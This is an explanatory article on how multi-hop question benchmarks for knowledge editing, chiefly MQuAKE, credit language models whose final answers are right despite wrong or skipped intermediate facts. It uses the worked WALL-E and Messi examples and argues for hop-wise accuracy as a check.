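# Right answers reached through wrong intermediate facts, and hop-wise accuracy as a check

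## Questions that need several facts, and how they are usually scored

A multi-hop question takes two or more facts, used in order, to answer. To answer "Where does the employer of WALL-E's creator have its headquarters?", a person has to work out who created WALL-E, then who employs that creator, then where the employer has its headquarters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer many such questions, and researchers mostly grade only the final answer. But a model can get the final answer right after getting an earlier fact wrong or skipping a step. Hop-wise answering accuracy (Hop-Acc), a score from December 2023, gives credit only when every intermediate step is also right.

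Most of the evidence about such runs comes from research on knowledge editing, in which researchers change some of the facts a model works with and test whether it reasons from the new ones. This research is well suited to finding wrong intermediate facts because the researchers know what the model should produce at every step.

### Triples, chains and hops

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Pixar, headquarters location, Emeryville). Triples form a chain when the object of one is the subject of the next. The WALL-E question uses a chain of three triples: (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton), (Andrew Stanton, employer, Pixar) and (Pixar, headquarters location, Emeryville). Each triple in the chain is a hop, so this is a three-hop question. Andrew Stanton and Pixar are its intermediate answers, and Emeryville is the final answer.

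*PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Hop-Acc, writes the general form of the chain as (s1, r1, o1), ..., (sn, rn, on), where each subject after the first equals the object before it and on is the final answer. The question names only s1, so the model has to find every other entity, whether or not it writes them down. Changing an early object can alter everything after it, because the next hop then starts from a different subject.

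### Stale facts and two ways to edit them

A model learns its facts from training text that stops at some date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) put questions about specific dates to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta whose training data end in September 2022. When asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. When asked for the coach of another club, NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name that appears nowhere in the paper's record of the club's coaches. A reader can't tell from the model's wording that the first answer is out of date and the second is invented.

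Retraining a model on newer text would refresh its facts, but it takes far too much compute to repeat each time a club changes its coach. Knowledge editing takes less compute. It changes the model's answers about particular facts and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Each such change, called an edit, keeps the subject and relation of a triple and replaces the old object with a new one. For example, an edit might replace Boris Johnson with Keir Starmer in the triple for the British prime minister. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort the methods into two families.

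One family of methods changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The best known is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Kevin Meng and colleagues. ROME treats a layer of the network as a lookup table that takes a vector k representing the subject and returns a vector v = Wk representing the object, where W is the layer's weight matrix. An edit adds a change Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k gives the vector for the new object, while the outputs for other subjects change as little as possible. ROME makes one edit at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), adjusts several layers and can handle about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods.

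The other family of methods leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the edits in an external edit memory, searches it while the model answers, and adds anything relevant to the model's prompt. Liu and colleagues note that this means extra work for every question and causes trouble when the store grows very large.

### MQuAKE and the WALL-E case

Early tests of knowledge editing mostly checked whether a model could recall the edited fact itself. A model can pass such a test and still fail on questions that depend on that fact. For example, if the British prime minister changes, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built the benchmark MQuAKE (Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing) in 2023 to test such questions, and found that editing methods that did well on recall of the edited facts failed badly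 on them.

The benchmark is built from Wikidata, a public database of triples. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an audit by a different team, describes how. The benchmark's designers kept 37 common relations and the most common fifth of the entities, and sampled chains of two, three or four hops from these. They then gave each chain's triples to the model GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote three phrasings of the question. Each case consists of one chain, its edits, its three phrasings, and its answers before and after editing.

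One of the benchmark's two parts, MQuAKE-CF (for "counterfactual"), uses invented edits, so no model can have learned the new answers from its training text. It has a little over 9,000 cases, but most papers use a subset of 3,000, MQuAKE-CF-3K, with 1,000 cases at each length. Gu and colleagues count 1,093 cases in the subset with one edited hop, 1,067 with two, 572 with three, and 268 with four, where every fact in the chain is new. Researchers also vary how many cases' edits apply at once, from a single case to all 3,000. When all of them apply, a method has to handle 2,786 different edits, most of which are irrelevant to the question being asked.

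MQuAKE-T (for "temporal") uses real changes that took place between April 2021 and April 2023. Its 1,868 cases are narrow in range, since they draw on only 96 different edits, with one edit per case, and all but two of the questions have two or three hops. A model trained on text from after April 2023 may already answer with the new facts. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answered 60.8% of the two-hop cases correctly before any editing. A high score on MQuAKE-T with a recent model is therefore weak evidence that the editing worked.

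The WALL-E question is a MQuAKE-CF case with two edits. One makes James Watt, the eighteenth-century engineer, the creator of WALL-E, and the other moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing.

| Hop | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton) | (WALL-E, creator, James Watt), an edit |
| 2 | (Andrew Stanton, employer, Pixar) | (James Watt, employer, University of Glasgow) |
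| 3 | (Pixar, headquarters location, Emeryville) | (University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Beijing), an edit |

So the right answer moves from Emeryville to Beijing. The fact in the middle row, that James Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, is true and was not edited. It became relevant only when the first edit brought Watt into the chain. The model has to supply this fact from its own knowledge, between two edited facts that contradict that knowledge. If the model misses the first edit, it answers Emeryville. If it uses the first edit but misses the second, it answers Glasgow.

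### Multi-hop accuracy and the rule of three tries

The usual score on MQuAKE is multi-hop accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's final answer is right, regardless of the intermediate steps. Each case has three phrasings of the question and one correct answer after the edits, and it counts as right if the model's final answer to at least one phrasing is correct. The model's answer must typically match the correct one exactly, as in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025). In the WALL-E case, a model needs to answer "Beijing" to only one of the three phrasings, and it makes no difference whether James Watt or the University of Glasgow came up along the way.

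The rule that one success in three is enough raises scores, possibly by a lot. Suppose a model has a chance p of answering any single phrasing correctly, and suppose the three tries are independent. All three fail with probability (1 − p)^3, so the case counts as right with probability

1 − (1 − p)^3.

If a model gets credit when any of three independent tries is right, a 30% chance of success per try gives a score of 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. A 50% chance gives 87.5%. In relative terms, the rule helps rare successes most. A 5% chance per try becomes 14.3%, nearly three times as much, while a 90% chance can hardly grow. This is a problem if some of the rare successes are flukes.

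These figures assume that the tries are independent, but they are not. The three phrasings share a chain, a set of edits and a model, so a model that lacks one fact, such as where James Watt worked, will probably fail on all of them. If the three always succeeded or failed together, the rule would not raise the score above 30% at p = 0.3. If instead the model always failed on half the cases and had an independent 60% chance on each phrasing in the other half, the average per phrasing would still be 30%, but the score would be half of 1 − 0.4^3, or 46.8%. The benchmark itself contains one shared cause of failure. Zhong and colleagues found that in 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three phrasings leave out part of the chain.

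The size of the boost depends on the model and the method, and calculating it requires separate results for each phrasing, not just the published multi-hop accuracy. Gu and colleagues kept the rule and also applied it to Hop-Acc, so both of their scores benefit from the extra tries. They had the model always choose its most probable next word, so the three tries differ only in the wording of the question.

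### How MeLLo and PokeMQA answer

Methods that search an edit memory have done much better on these questions than methods that change weights. *HyperPatch* (Chan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the open model Qwen3-8B, using a revised version of the 3,000 cases. With one case's edits in force at a time, the weight-changing methods ROME and MEMIT reached multi-hop accuracies of 34.7% and 29.2%, against 51.9% for MeLLo, which searches a memory. With all the edits in force, ROME fell to 11.1%, MEMIT to 1.6% and MeLLo to 43.3%. ROME and MEMIT scored lower even though the experimenters gave them the correct sub-questions.

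MeLLo comes from the same 2023 paper as MQuAKE. It turns each edit into a plain sentence and stores the sentences in the edit memory. Then it has the model split the multi-hop question into single-hop sub-questions and answer them in turn, a procedure known as decomposition. The prompt contains a few demonstrations, that is, solved examples which show the model the steps and the format. At each hop the following happens:

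1. The model writes the next sub-question.
2. It writes a tentative answer from its own knowledge.
3. A separate search program finds the edit in memory that is closest in meaning to the sub-question and adds it to the prompt.
4. The model judges whether this edit contradicts its tentative answer. If so, it takes its answer from the edit. If not, it keeps the answer it had.
5. The answer becomes the subject of the next sub-question or, at the last hop, the final answer.

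In a successful run on the WALL-E case, the model first generates the subquestion of who created WALL-E and tentatively answers Andrew Stanton. The search returns the edit that names James Watt as the creator, so the model detects the contradiction and changes its intermediate answer to James Watt. The next subquestion is who employed James Watt, and the model answers the University of Glasgow. No edit covers this, but the search still returns the closest one, perhaps the edit about the university's headquarters. The model has to recognize that this edit is about something else and keep its own answer. At the third hop, it tentatively places the headquarters in Glasgow, the search returns the Beijing edit, and the model switches to Beijing.

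The fourth step is difficult because the model has to compare two statements that may share few words and decide whether both can be true, while also splitting up a question, with only a handful of demonstrations to learn from. Gu and colleagues argue that the two tasks interfere with each other. In their method, PokeMQA, the model still writes the sub-questions and the answers, but it writes no tentative answer. Instead, a separate component, the scope detector, decides whether any edit in memory answers the current sub-question.

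The scope detector has two small text classifiers. The first encodes the sub-question and each edit separately and measures how far apart they are, which is quick enough to run over the whole memory. It keeps every edit it gives a probability of at least 0.5. If only one edit remains, the detector returns it. If several remain, the second classifier takes the sub-question together with each of them as input, and the detector returns the most probable edit if that probability is also at least 0.5. The model answers from the returned edit, or from its own knowledge if the detector returns nothing. At the second hop of the WALL-E case, the model should therefore have no irrelevant sentence about headquarters to reject.

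The second classifier helps noticeably only when the memory is large. With GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, it raised multi-hop accuracy from 67.1% to 67.3% when only one case's edits were in force, and from 40.9% to 45.9% when all cases' edits were. Gu and colleagues trained both classifiers on edits from the rest of MQuAKE-CF, after removing any that shared a subject and relation with the test cases. Zhong and colleagues point out that, with only 37 relations in the whole benchmark, training and test edits are still much alike, which may give PokeMQA an advantage it would not have elsewhere.

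PokeMQA also helps the model with the first sub-question, where it has the least information. A program picks out the main entity in the question, looks it up in Wikidata and adds a short description, such as "Messi, a human", to the prompt.

The separation improved final-answer accuracy with the models of 2023. On GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, with one case's edits applied, PokeMQA reached 67.3% and MeLLo 57.4%. In tests by Chan and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, PokeMQA no longer led, scoring 51.4% to MeLLo's 51.9%. Gu and colleagues had expected something like this, since MeLLo gains a great deal from a more capable model.

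PokeMQA's prompt also requires the model to use a fixed sentence format to name the entity it reaches after each sub-question. A program can therefore extract the intermediate answers from the model's output, and Hop-Acc compares them with the entities in the benchmark's own chain.

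## How wrong intermediate facts can end in the right answer

Gu and colleagues call it unreliable reasoning when a model reaches the right answer through false facts, which they divide into two kinds. An outdated fact held before an edit but not after it, while a non-existent fact held at neither time. A skipped hop is a different kind of failure, in which the model's written steps leave out one of the sub-questions and its answer but may contain nothing false.

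Gu and colleagues illustrate unreliable reasoning with a question about the continent of Lionel Messi's football club. The right answer is Europe, and the model gets there through one outdated fact and one non-existent fact. To see how this can happen, take a constructed version in which an edit moves Messi from Inter Miami, in the United States, to Arsenal, in England. The gold path, meaning the benchmark's own sequence of entities after all edits, is then Messi, Arsenal, Europe. A model might use any of these facts along the way:

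| Fact | Before the edit | After the edit | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami) | true | false | outdated |
| (Messi, plays for, Arsenal) | false | true | the edit |
| (Inter Miami, continent, North America) | true | true | true, but off the gold path |
| (Inter Miami, continent, Europe) | false | false | non-existent |
| (Messi, plays for, Barcelona) | false | false | non-existent |

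A fact can be off the gold path and still be true. For example, if a model wrongly names Inter Miami at one hop and then places the club in North America at the next, only the earlier hop is wrong.

Barcelona is a borderline case. Messi played there until 2021, so in everyday language the fact is out of date. But under the definition it is non-existent, because the edit replaced Inter Miami, and Barcelona was already wrong just before the edit. A model trained on old text could easily produce Barcelona.

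"True" and "false" here depend on the edits, not on the real world. In the WALL-E case, the edited facts place the University of Glasgow's headquarters in Beijing, so a model that places the headquarters in Glasgow is using an outdated fact.

### Two errors that cancel

In the constructed Messi case, the model misses the edit and writes that Messi plays for Inter Miami. It then writes that Inter Miami is in Europe and answers Europe, which is correct. The first fact is outdated and the second was never true. If the model had made only the first error, it would have answered North America and been marked wrong.

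Two errors should rarely cancel out if they are independent. Suppose a model misses the edit 30% of the time, puts a club on the wrong continent 2% of the time, and picks among the five other continents at random when it does. The errors then cancel in 0.3 × 0.02 ÷ 5, or about 0.1%, of cases. The chance is even smaller when the answer is a city or a person, because there are far more wrong answers to choose from. But a model's errors are not random. If it associates football clubs with Europe, it will put an unfamiliar club there more often than anywhere else.

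### Many-to-one relations

A more common route probably involves only one error. Suppose the model writes that Messi plays for Barcelona, and then, correctly, that Barcelona is in Europe. The answer is right even though the club is wrong, because thousands of clubs are on the same continent. If half of the clubs a model might name by mistake are European, a randomly chosen wrong club gives the right answer half the time.

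Whether a wrong entity leads to a wrong answer depends on the next relation. *MQuAKE* (2023) includes both continent and spouse relations. If the question asks for the spouse of a film's director and the model has the wrong director, it will almost certainly give the wrong spouse, because two directors hardly ever share one. Relations such as country of citizenship fall between continent and spouse, since a wrong person is often from the right country.

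In a longer chain, the wrong path has several chances to rejoin the right one. Say the model gets the first entity of a four-hop question wrong but answers every later sub-question correctly for whatever entity it has reached. Write c2, c3 and c4 for the chances that the second, third and fourth relations lead the wrong entity and the right one to the same object. If these are independent, the model ends with the right answer with probability

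1 − (1 − c2)(1 − c3)(1 − c4).

With chances of 30%, 10% and 0, this comes to 37%. Once the two paths meet, they stay together because the remaining sub-questions are the same.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-KE++*, describe a case in which an edit makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, a van, and the question asks where the manufacturer has its headquarters. A model trained with an earlier method, Reason-KE, found the edit but then answered Houston instead of Washington, D.C. Multi-hop accuracy counts this as a failure. If the question had gone one hop further and asked for the country of the headquarters, the same mistake would have led to the right answer, the United States, and the run would have counted as a success.

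Edits can also make a wrong intermediate entity more likely to lead to a wrong answer. One of the solved examples in PokeMQA's prompt asks for the capital of the country of citizenship of Ivanka Trump's spouse. An edit makes Jared Kushner a Canadian, so the right answer is Ottawa. Before this edit, a model could name almost any American as the husband and still reach Washington. After it, the model has to name Kushner or another Canadian to reach Ottawa.

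### What the construction of MQuAKE rules out

Many real changes to intermediate facts don't change the answer to a multi-hop question. When Messi left Barcelona for Paris Saint-Germain in 2021, the answer to "On which continent is Messi's club?" was still Europe. A model with only the old facts could answer correctly, and nobody could tell from the answer that it had the wrong club.

*MQuAKE* rules this out by keeping an invented edit only if it changes the final answer. A chain made up entirely of pre-edit facts therefore leads to the old answer, which is always wrong. In the WALL-E case, Andrew Stanton, Pixar and Emeryville are consistent with one another, but Emeryville is scored as wrong.

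In a two-hop question, a model that misses the edit at the first hop starts the second hop from the old intermediate entity. If it then states the fact that held for that entity before the edits, it reaches the old answer and fails. To reach the new answer, it must state something else about the old entity, which will be a non-existent fact unless another edit makes it true. This is why the Messi example needs an outdated fact followed by a non-existent one.

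Longer questions leave more room for wrong intermediate facts to end in the right answer, because the rule compares only the final answers. For example, a question might ask for the capital of the country where a film's director is a citizen. One edit replaces a British director with another British director, and a second moves the capital of the United Kingdom to Angri, a town in Italy. (The capital edit appears in one of Gu and colleagues' prompts; the rest of the case is constructed.) The final answer changes from London to Angri, so the case passes the rule. A model that misses the first edit uses the outdated director, but it still reaches the United Kingdom, finds the capital edit and correctly answers Angri.

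The rule also treats each case separately, while experimenters often apply the edits of all 3,000 cases at once. According to *DeepEdit* (2024), edits from other cases then invalidate the listed answers of 998 cases. Suppose another case contained an edit giving James Watt a new employer. The University of Glasgow would no longer be the correct employer, but the benchmark would still list Beijing as the answer to the WALL-E question. A model that overlooked the new employer would get the point despite using an outdated fact, while a model that applied every edit correctly would lose it. Comparing the steps with the gold path would not reveal the mistake, since the gold path contains the same outdated employer.

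### Answers that leak from the edits

In the WALL-E case, a model can search the edits for a sentence about headquarters, find the one about the University of Glasgow, and copy "Beijing" from it without working out who created WALL-E or where that person worked. This is an answer leak, which means that the final answer is also the object of a fact the model receives.

*Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) includes another MQuAKE case of this kind. One edit makes the music manager Lou Pearlman a citizen of India, and another makes Taloga the capital of India. The question asks for the capital of Pearlman's country. Taloga is a tiny town in Oklahoma, so a model that gives it as the answer almost certainly got it from the second edit, but the answer isn't evidence that the model connected Pearlman with India.

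Wu and colleagues found leaks in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K, or 62%. Most of these leaks were unavoidable because every fact in the chain is an edit, including the last one, whose object is the answer. Gu and colleagues counted 1,065 such cases (487 two-hop, 310 three-hop and 268 four-hop). The remaining 787 leaks come from the 1,935 cases in which at least one hop is unedited.

To test whether methods depend on these leaks, Wu and colleagues reran the leaked cases with distractors, which are irrelevant edits added to the relevant ones. For each relevant edit, a search program picked the most similar edits from elsewhere in the dataset. In the Volkswagen case, the distractors name SpaceX as the manufacturer of an engine and of an aircraft. In the WALL-E case, a distractor might give another organisation's headquarters, so a model that copied the first headquarters in its input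 would often be wrong. If it picked at random between the right edit and one such distractor, it would be right half the time, and with two distractors a third of the time.

Wu and colleagues label the test's levels as 0, 2 and 4 distractors, but they describe them as having zero, one or two distractors per relevant edit. The labels match this description only when a case has two relevant edits. A caption in their earlier paper, *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, instead gives two or four per relevant edit, so the exact number of distractors is uncertain.

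They compared six methods. MeLLo and PokeMQA ran on the large model DeepSeek-V3, and the other four on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. EditCoT has the model draft a chain of reasoning, then revises it based on the edits. RAE stores facts as a graph and removes the irrelevant ones. Reason-KE trains the model to judge which supplied edits are relevant before reasoning from them, and Reason-KE++ adds further training that rewards correct intermediate steps.

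Wu and colleagues report accuracy for the 1,852 leaked cases and for all 3,000 cases, but not for the 1,148 cases without a leak. If A is the accuracy on all cases and L the accuracy on the leaked ones, the accuracy on the rest is (3,000A − 1,852L) ÷ 1,148, assuming that both scores come from the same runs. The last two columns show the results.

| Method | Leaked, 0 distractors | Leaked, 2 | Leaked, 4 | No leak, 0 distractors | No leak, 4 |
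|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 56.8% | 48.1% | 46.5% | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| PokeMQA | 60.2% | 51.3% | 50.3% | 43.5% | 38.1% |
| EditCoT | 64.3% | 25.5% | 27.3% | 60.0% | 44.5% |
| RAE | 95.0% | 88.8% | 85.2% | 52.6% | 40.0% |
| Reason-KE | 97.1% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 88.6% | 72.7% |
| Reason-KE++ | 99.6% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 85.5% |

EditCoT lost more than half of its accuracy on the leaked cases when distractors were added, which is about what one would expect of a method that often takes its answer from whichever edit looks right. Reason-KE and Reason-KE++ hardly changed. Wu and colleagues conclude that these two methods reason rather than rely on the leak. The result does count against blind copying, which would have failed much more often.

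But that conclusion looks too strong given the cases without a leak, where the answer was not among the edits. In those cases, four distractors lowered Reason-KE's score by about 16 percentage points and Reason-KE++'s by about 11. This damage was almost invisible when the answer was among the edits. A model may recognise which edit contains the answer without following the chain that leads to it. For example, it might link James Watt with the University of Glasgow and pick out the Beijing edit without working out who employed whom.

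The gap between leaked and other cases also doesn't measure how much copying took place. A model that reasons through every hop benefits too when an edit supplies the last fact, because it doesn't have to recall that fact. The two groups may also differ in number of hops, which matters a great deal for some methods. Without distractors, MeLLo scored 80.9% on two-hop questions and 9.3% on four-hop ones.

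An experiment in the earlier paper better shows what a model can do without written steps. The experimenters trained a version of Reason-KE to give only the answer. Without distractors, it scored 92.0% on the 3,000 cases, close to the full method's 93.8%. With distractors, its score fell to 50.6% and then 38.4%, while the full method still scored 87.5% at the highest distractor level. The two lower scores are close to the half and the third that choosing blindly between look-alike edits would give, but this may be a coincidence, since the test wasn't limited to leaked cases.

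Copying final answers can't explain all of the 92.0%. Even if this version got all 1,852 leaked cases right by copying, it must also have correctly answered at least 907 (79%) of the other 1,148, in which no edit contained the answer. The model may have worked through some of the hops without writing them down, or it may have picked up other regularities from its training on more than 9,000 MQuAKE cases. The experiment does establish that, when a prompt contains only relevant edits, a high score requires hardly any skill at telling relevant edits from irrelevant ones.

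### Skipped hops

A model can also skip a hop without generating a false statement. In the WALL-E case, its first sub-question might be who created the film, which it answers with James Watt, using the edit. Its next sub-question might be where Watt's employer has its headquarters, which combines two hops. The search returns the edit about the University of Glasgow, and the model answers Beijing. The two facts it used, (WALL-E, creator, James Watt) and (University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Beijing), are both true after the edits, but its output omits the fact that connects them, that Watt worked for the university.

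Gu and colleagues give an example of this kind, about the band Buckcherry, in which the model goes from a country to its head of state without asking the sub-question in between. They attribute this to the model failing to follow the demonstrations. They define unreliable reasoning only in terms of outdated and non-existent facts, so a run like this falls outside their definition, even though its stated path (the sequence of entities named in the model's text) would not match the gold path.

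The written steps don't show what happened at the missing hop. The model may have retrieved where Watt worked without writing it down, as a person might, or it may have copied the only headquarters mentioned. Leaks make the second possibility more likely, because they let a model finish without the missing fact. Better information or a better search can correct a false fact, but more information will not necessarily make a model write out a step it has omitted.

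### Guesses from common associations

A model can get an intermediate fact wrong and still answer correctly because the right answer is a common one. Suppose a question asks for the native language of a novel's author, and an edit replaces a French author with an English one. The model misses the edit and names a third author, a native Spanish speaker, but answers English because that is the usual answer to such questions. If English is right in 30% of these cases, a model that always answers English will score 30% on them, whichever author it names.

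This differs from a many-to-one relation, where the answer is true of the wrong entity the model named. If the model in the Barcelona run had named a club in Brazil, its answer would have changed, whereas a model that answers Europe to every question about football would still have answered Europe.

It can be hard to tell from the text alone whether two errors happened to cancel or the model had its answer before it wrote the steps. A model that has already reached the answer "Europe" may still write out the steps its prompt requires, including the false claim that Inter Miami is in Europe, to reach that answer.

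MQuAKE's invented edits limit how much a model can gain by guessing from its associations. The model's strongest associations usually point to the facts before the edits, and the old final answer is always marked wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that links Stan Lee with Iron Man and ignores an edit naming Alan Moore. A model is also unlikely to guess an invented fact such as Taloga being the capital of India. A guess succeeds only when the new answer is a common one, such as a large country, a widely spoken language or a continent.

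## Why a right answer by a wrong path weakens what a score tells us

Researchers who move Lionel Messi to another club by an invented edit, and then ask a model which continent the club is on, have no interest in the answer itself. They want to know whether the model can combine current facts, because that ability would help with thousands of questions they didn't ask. The argument that lucky right answers get in the way has four steps:

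1. A test score serves as evidence of an ability, here the ability to combine current facts.
2. It is good evidence only if a model without the ability would rarely answer correctly.
3. On some types of question, wrong paths often lead to the right answer.
4. So the score overstates the ability, by an amount that differs between methods and between datasets.

The claim about wrong paths is the most open to doubt because it depends on which questions are used and on what counts as a wrong path.

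### From a score to an ability

Psychologists call the link between a score and the trait behind it construct validity. They developed standards for it because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a reference answer, as MQuAKE does. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what its designers intended. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly objects that researchers often report benchmark results as if these were the capabilities themselves.

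Almost everyone who uses MQuAKE draws conclusions that go beyond the benchmark. Gu and colleagues, for example, wanted a measure of "models' reasoning ability", and people compare editing methods on MQuAKE to choose one for other questions. A cautious researcher could avoid overstating a result by drawing no such conclusions and treating 70% only as a score on MQuAKE.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an account of validity that Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined. On this account, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement to a particular interpretation and use. The same 70% score can therefore be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

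Treating multi-hop accuracy as a measure of an ability assumes, among other things, that models without the ability rarely answer correctly. Suppose that a model with the ability always answers correctly. If a model without it would be right one time in a hundred, a right answer multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by a hundred, but if a model without it would be right half the time, a right answer only doubles those odds.

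Exam boards have long dealt with a simple version of this problem. Blind guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and anyone reading the score can allow for that. Bean and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks: measure anything besides the ability being tested that affects the score, and adjust for it. Open questions can need this adjustment too, even though a model could write any of millions of answers. A question about a continent, for example, has only about half a dozen plausible answers, and counting them isn't enough to work out how often a model gets the right one by luck.

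### How often a wrong path ends in the right answer

Many-to-one relations occur in arithmetic as well as in facts about clubs and continents. In a case from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), which covers problems that mix logic with arithmetic, a model calculated a value as 26,047 when it should have been 25,913. A later step took the smaller of two numbers. One was −69, and the other was more than two million with either value. The result was therefore −69 either way, and the model got full marks for its answer but 0.6 on a score that checked its steps.

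In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) come close to directly measuring how often this happens. They gave ten models questions together with the text needed to answer them, and human annotators labelled every step in 437 of the resulting chains of reasoning. Among the chains with at least one step that the text did not support, 49.5% still ended in the right answer (51.6% for multi-hop questions and 47.3% for deduction questions).

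That is very high, but there are several reasons not to apply it to models in general. Pham and colleagues picked these chains because three language models had disagreed about them, which probably favoured borderline steps over obvious errors. They also counted a step as unfaithful if it brought in outside knowledge, so some of the unfaithful steps may have been true. And the deduction questions came from multiple-choice exams, where a model can guess the right answer.

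A study of harder questions suggests the opposite. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately, so that they would count a false step even if the answer was right. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false steps, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite a false step.

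Of the 107 solutions with an error, 24, or 22%, still reached the right answer. But when the team examined those 24 errors, most did not matter. Eight were either in an exploratory branch or corrected by the model before it concluded. Seven were side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra too small to affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. Among the 85 solutions whose argument failed, then, 2 reached the right answer, or about 2%.

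Both lucky answers were coarse, since one was only a direction and the other a count. The first question was whether a certain quantity goes up or down when a player fits a mute to a violin's bridge. The model chose "down" because the amplitude falls, but the quantity in question was a resonance frequency, which also falls because of the added mass. The second question was how many values in a series lie below 14. The model treated two of the values as identical when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was correct because both are below 14.

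The 2% is as unrepresentative as the 49.5%, but in the opposite direction. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, and the labels involve judgement, since the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. Together, the two studies suggest that there is no general rate at which wrong paths lead to right answers. Wrong paths often succeed when few answers are possible or when many different intermediate results lead to the same answer, and seldom succeed otherwise. MQuAKE contains questions of both types.

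### The arithmetic of lucky answers

Let h be the share of cases that a method solves by the right path, and let g be the chance that it reaches the right answer anyway in one of the remaining cases. Its accuracy A is then

A = h + (1 − h)g.

The score exceeds h by (1 − h)g. A method that never takes the right path scores g rather than zero, and the weaker a method is, the more cases it has in which to be lucky. This is enough to put two methods in the wrong order:

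| Method | Right path (h) | Luck otherwise (g) | Accuracy (A) | Right answers that came by the right path (h ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 57% |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 94% |

Method X wins on accuracy, though it follows the right path far less often. Gu and colleagues measured reversals of this kind on MQuAKE-T.

A rewritten form of the equation makes it easier to see when a reversal can happen. The share of wrong answers is

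1 − A = (1 − h)(1 − g).

If two methods have the same g, the one with the higher h also has the higher accuracy, and luck only narrows the gap between them. With g at 0.50 for both, X would score 0.70 and Y would score 0.80, so a 20-point difference in h would become a 10-point difference in accuracy. The order can change only if the methods differ in g.

The methods seem to differ in g, the share of questions answered correctly among those where the path is wrong. Solving the equation for g gives (A − h) ÷ (1 − h), and we can use Hop-Acc for h. On MQuAKE-CF-3K, using GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct with one case's edits in force at a time, MeLLo had a multi-hop accuracy of 57.4% and a Hop-Acc of 28.8%, so its g is about 0.40. PokeMQA had 67.3% and 56.4%, so its g is about 0.25. g also varies by dataset. On MQuAKE-T, with the same model, it rises to about 0.75 for MeLLo but only to 0.28 for PokeMQA.

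These values are rough, and probably too high as measures of luck. Hop-Acc rejects a run that skips a hop, even if the model used the missing fact without stating it. The values are also higher because only one of three phrasings has to succeed. If the phrasings were independent, a 16% chance of a lucky answer on each would produce MeLLo's 0.40, and a 9% chance would produce PokeMQA's 0.25.

The underlying model makes a difference as well. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid-DMKG*, built a benchmark of two- to five-hop questions that begin with a picture, for instance of a musician whose identity an edit has changed. They ran their own editing method on three models. With LLaVA it answered 53.8% of the questions correctly, and with BLIP-2 47.6%. But on their hop-wise score, which requires right answers to the sub-questions as well, the two models were only one point apart, at 29.9%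 and 28.9%. The equation gives a g of 0.34 for LLaVA and 0.26 for BLIP-2, so most of LLaVA's lead came from questions on which it had failed at least one hop. (Yuan and colleagues' hop-wise score isn't the same as Gu and colleagues', so it would be unwise to compare these values with MeLLo's.)

The mix of questions can also change a score, even when the method stays the same. Suppose a method takes the right path 40% of the time on every type of question, with a g of 0.50 on continent questions and 0 on spouse questions. It will score 0.70 on continent questions and 0.40 on spouse questions. A test with equal numbers of each gives 0.55, while one with four continent questions for every spouse question gives 0.64.

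Real progress can also go unnoticed. Suppose a change to method X raises the share of cases where it takes the right path from 40% to 50%, but the method already answered all of those additional cases correctly by luck. Its accuracy stays at 0.70, while g falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Developers who track only accuracy would conclude that the change did nothing and might well discard it.

### Changing the question

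The overstatement matters because a wrong intermediate fact that leads to the right answer on one question can lead to a wrong answer on another. In the constructed Messi case, a model that names Barcelona instead of Arsenal still gets the continent right. But if asked for the club's stadium, it will answer Camp Nou instead of the Emirates Stadium. Clubs rarely share a stadium, so a model that names the wrong club will usually get this question wrong.

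In the equation, moving from continents to stadiums brings g close to zero and leaves h unchanged. Method X's score then drops from 0.70 to about 0.40, and method Y's from 0.64 to about 0.60. Someone who chose X for its score on the continent questions would have picked the worse method for stadiums, and probably for coaches, owners and kit colours too.

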